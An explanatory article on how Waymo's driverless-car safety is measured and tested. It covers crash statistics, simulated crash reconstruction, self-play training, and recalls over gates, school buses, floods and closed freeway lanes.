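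The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because smaller groups give less certain results, and researchers commonly do the same with other car safety systems. But an update can introduce a new fault, as one did in August 2025. Waymo began replacing that version after 11 weeks. At 4 million miles a week, a version would cover about 44 million miles in that time. If nobody died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 6.8 per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate. Evidence about the safety of a new version therefore has to come mostly from other sources, such as simulation.

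### Rebuilding crashes in simulation

To rebuild a crash, engineers work out the path and speed of everyone involved and reproduce them in a simulator. They then replace one of the drivers with their software and see whether the crash still happens.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second role is the harder test, because a car that obeys speed limits and red lights will not start many fatal crashes. Both results depend on the accuracy of Waymo's reconstructions.

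Engineers can also vary a crash after reconstructing it. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board says the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before the collision, and that the child reported minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit the child. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder.

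If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared and hit the child at 6 mph, it braked for about 3.6 metres before the impact and needed another half metre to stop. A driver who braked equally hard but 0.3 seconds later would have hit the child at about 14 mph. With a delay of half a second, the driver would have hit the child before braking. Waymo's claim therefore depends heavily on the reaction time it assumes for an attentive person.

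Engineers can turn one real failure into hundreds of simulated ones by changing the details, such as making a child run faster or the road wet. But other people's recorded movements stop being realistic once the software acts differently from the original driver. If it brakes earlier, the car behind will follow its recorded path and drive into it. Engineers need a model of how the driver behind would have reacted, and the model may be wrong.

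Simulation can also test a rare danger many times, because each run can start just before the danger occurs. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once in every 100,000 miles, and the simulated car hits the child in 20 of 10,000 encounters. The estimated rate is then one collision per 50 million miles. On the road, 10,000 encounters would take a billion miles of driving.

This estimate still needs real data on how often children run out and from what distance. If engineers simulate more of the difficult encounters, they have to correct the total by importance weighting.

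### Drivers trained on simulated crashes

Gigaflow, which researchers at Apple published in 2025, trains a driver entirely in simulation through *self-play*, in which copies of the same policy drive all the cars. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which the cars at first moved randomly and crashed frequently. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and *TerraZero* (2026) points out that this creates harder situations without anyone having to design them.

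*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that Gigaflow's training covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, more than three and a half times the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The trained policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres for each collision or departure from the road. By comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents* cites human rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

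The figure for Gigaflow comes from traffic made up of its own copies, so it does not show how the policy would drive among people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested other self-play drivers in unfamiliar traffic. Those trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among their own copies, but they did worse among cars that followed a different driving model, and more training did not close the gap. Gigaflow reduces this problem by varying the rewards during training so that its copies drive in different styles, which the paper describes as highly effective. But people may drive in ways that no variation of the reward produces, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play drivers may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

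Researchers have begun to test self-play outside its own simulators. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies a teacher-and-student method like ANYmal's to driving, with a student that receives only images. After some adaptation to real images, the student also did well on benchmarks based on real observations. These benchmarks can show whether a driving system interprets real scenes sensibly, but not how often it would crash over millions of miles.

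A group that hopes to put such a driver on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with other software. They report in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) that their models did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

### Gates and chains

Waymo's recalls show which mistakes its simulations and tests did not prevent. These recalls are usually software updates, because Waymo owns the cars. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), describes a recall of 1,212 cars that could hit gates, chains and similar barriers.

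NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions between Waymo vehicles and barriers since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, but gives no further cause.

Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and was working on updates when the investigation began, but its cars kept hitting barriers while engineers worked on the problem. Waymo does not say whether it knew about the weakness before the first collision. The main update came out in November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by late December, more than four months before Waymo decided to issue a recall. Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely.

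### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may cross the road. Waymo had designed its cars to do so, but also not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. In 2025, the second requirement caused cars to drive past buses that were still stopped.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an August update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo found the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. In October, after media reports, NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

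Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and no car had hit anyone. This is little reassurance, because twelve cases could easily have passed without harm even if each carried a one-in-six risk of hitting a child.

The engineers had anticipated the hazard but not how two sensible rules would interact after an update. A simulation might have caught this, but only if the simulated bus had also made the software calculate that the car was in its way.

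The update did not end the violations. Topka, an official at NHTSA, emailed Waymo on 24 November about 19 incidents that the Austin school district in Texas had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). Waymo had tested its software with the district's buses in December. Those tests provided real experience without endangering children, but they did not prevent the later violations.

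One violation on 12 January seems to have had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car was the first to stop for the bus, then sent a remote employee a question about whether the bus had active signals. It then passed the bus while students were boarding, so the option of consulting a person did not prevent the violation.

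In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the 2025 update was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Flooded roads

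On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had been stuck in high water in the city on 4 April.

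The car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle. More simulated practice at spotting water would not have helped if the software still treated deep water like a puddle.

On the day of the accident, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This designed limit needed no new training, and Waymo applied it while still working on a final remedy. It also affects the crash comparison, because people keep driving in some of the weather that Waymo's cars now avoid.

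### Closed freeway lanes

Cars running the same software can make the same mistake almost at once. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. Six others had driven past closure signs in Phoenix in April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so seven entries in one day are not seven separate pieces of evidence about how common the fault was.

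Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software in June and began returning them on the 25th. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures, which did not depend on a car recognising a cone.

The problem came back in November, when three cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has fixed the fault. Waymo stopped using freeways across the country and issued another recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports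 that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo issued a separate recall the same day because of a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Engineers can simulate this situation, but only if they think to include it.

### Mistakes that crash rates miss

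Few of these mistakes affect Waymo's crash rates. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds a crash-free mile to the total, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The cars crash much less often than people do in the conditions measured, but they have been recalled repeatedly because they sometimes make dangerous mistakes that a competent human driver would rarely make.

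The gate collisions and the lost car in San Antonio count as real failures under the definition used for robots, but most of the school bus and freeway cases do not, because they caused no harm. Engineers could still learn from them. Waymo found the first school bus case in its own monitoring data, without a crash. Engineers can learn from harmless cases only if somebody looks for them and has a rule to check them against, such as the law on school buses.

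Waymo supplied much of this evidence. NHTSA can investigate missing crash reports, and outside researchers can check Waymo's totals against the public ones. The recall reports are harder to check. Waymo wrote the accounts in them, and none of the four gives a cause in the field for it, although some explain part of it elsewhere. The reports also do not describe how Waymo used simulation to develop or test the fixes, so readers cannot tell how much each fix depended on real events and how much on simulated ones.

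### Records for household robots

NHTSA's reporting order applies to vehicles, so it doesn't cover a household robot that scalds somebody. For a comparison like Waymo's, the manufacturer would have to publish the robot's hours of use as well as its accidents. Researchers would also need to know how often people scald each other per hour of cooking, and hospital records count the injuries without recording how long people spent cooking.

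By the rule of three, a maker would need about 300,000 hours without a scalding to show that its robot scalds someone less than once in 100,000 hours. A thousand robots that each cooked for two hours a day would take 150 days to reach that total. If an update changed how they handled hot liquids, the maker would have to start the count again.
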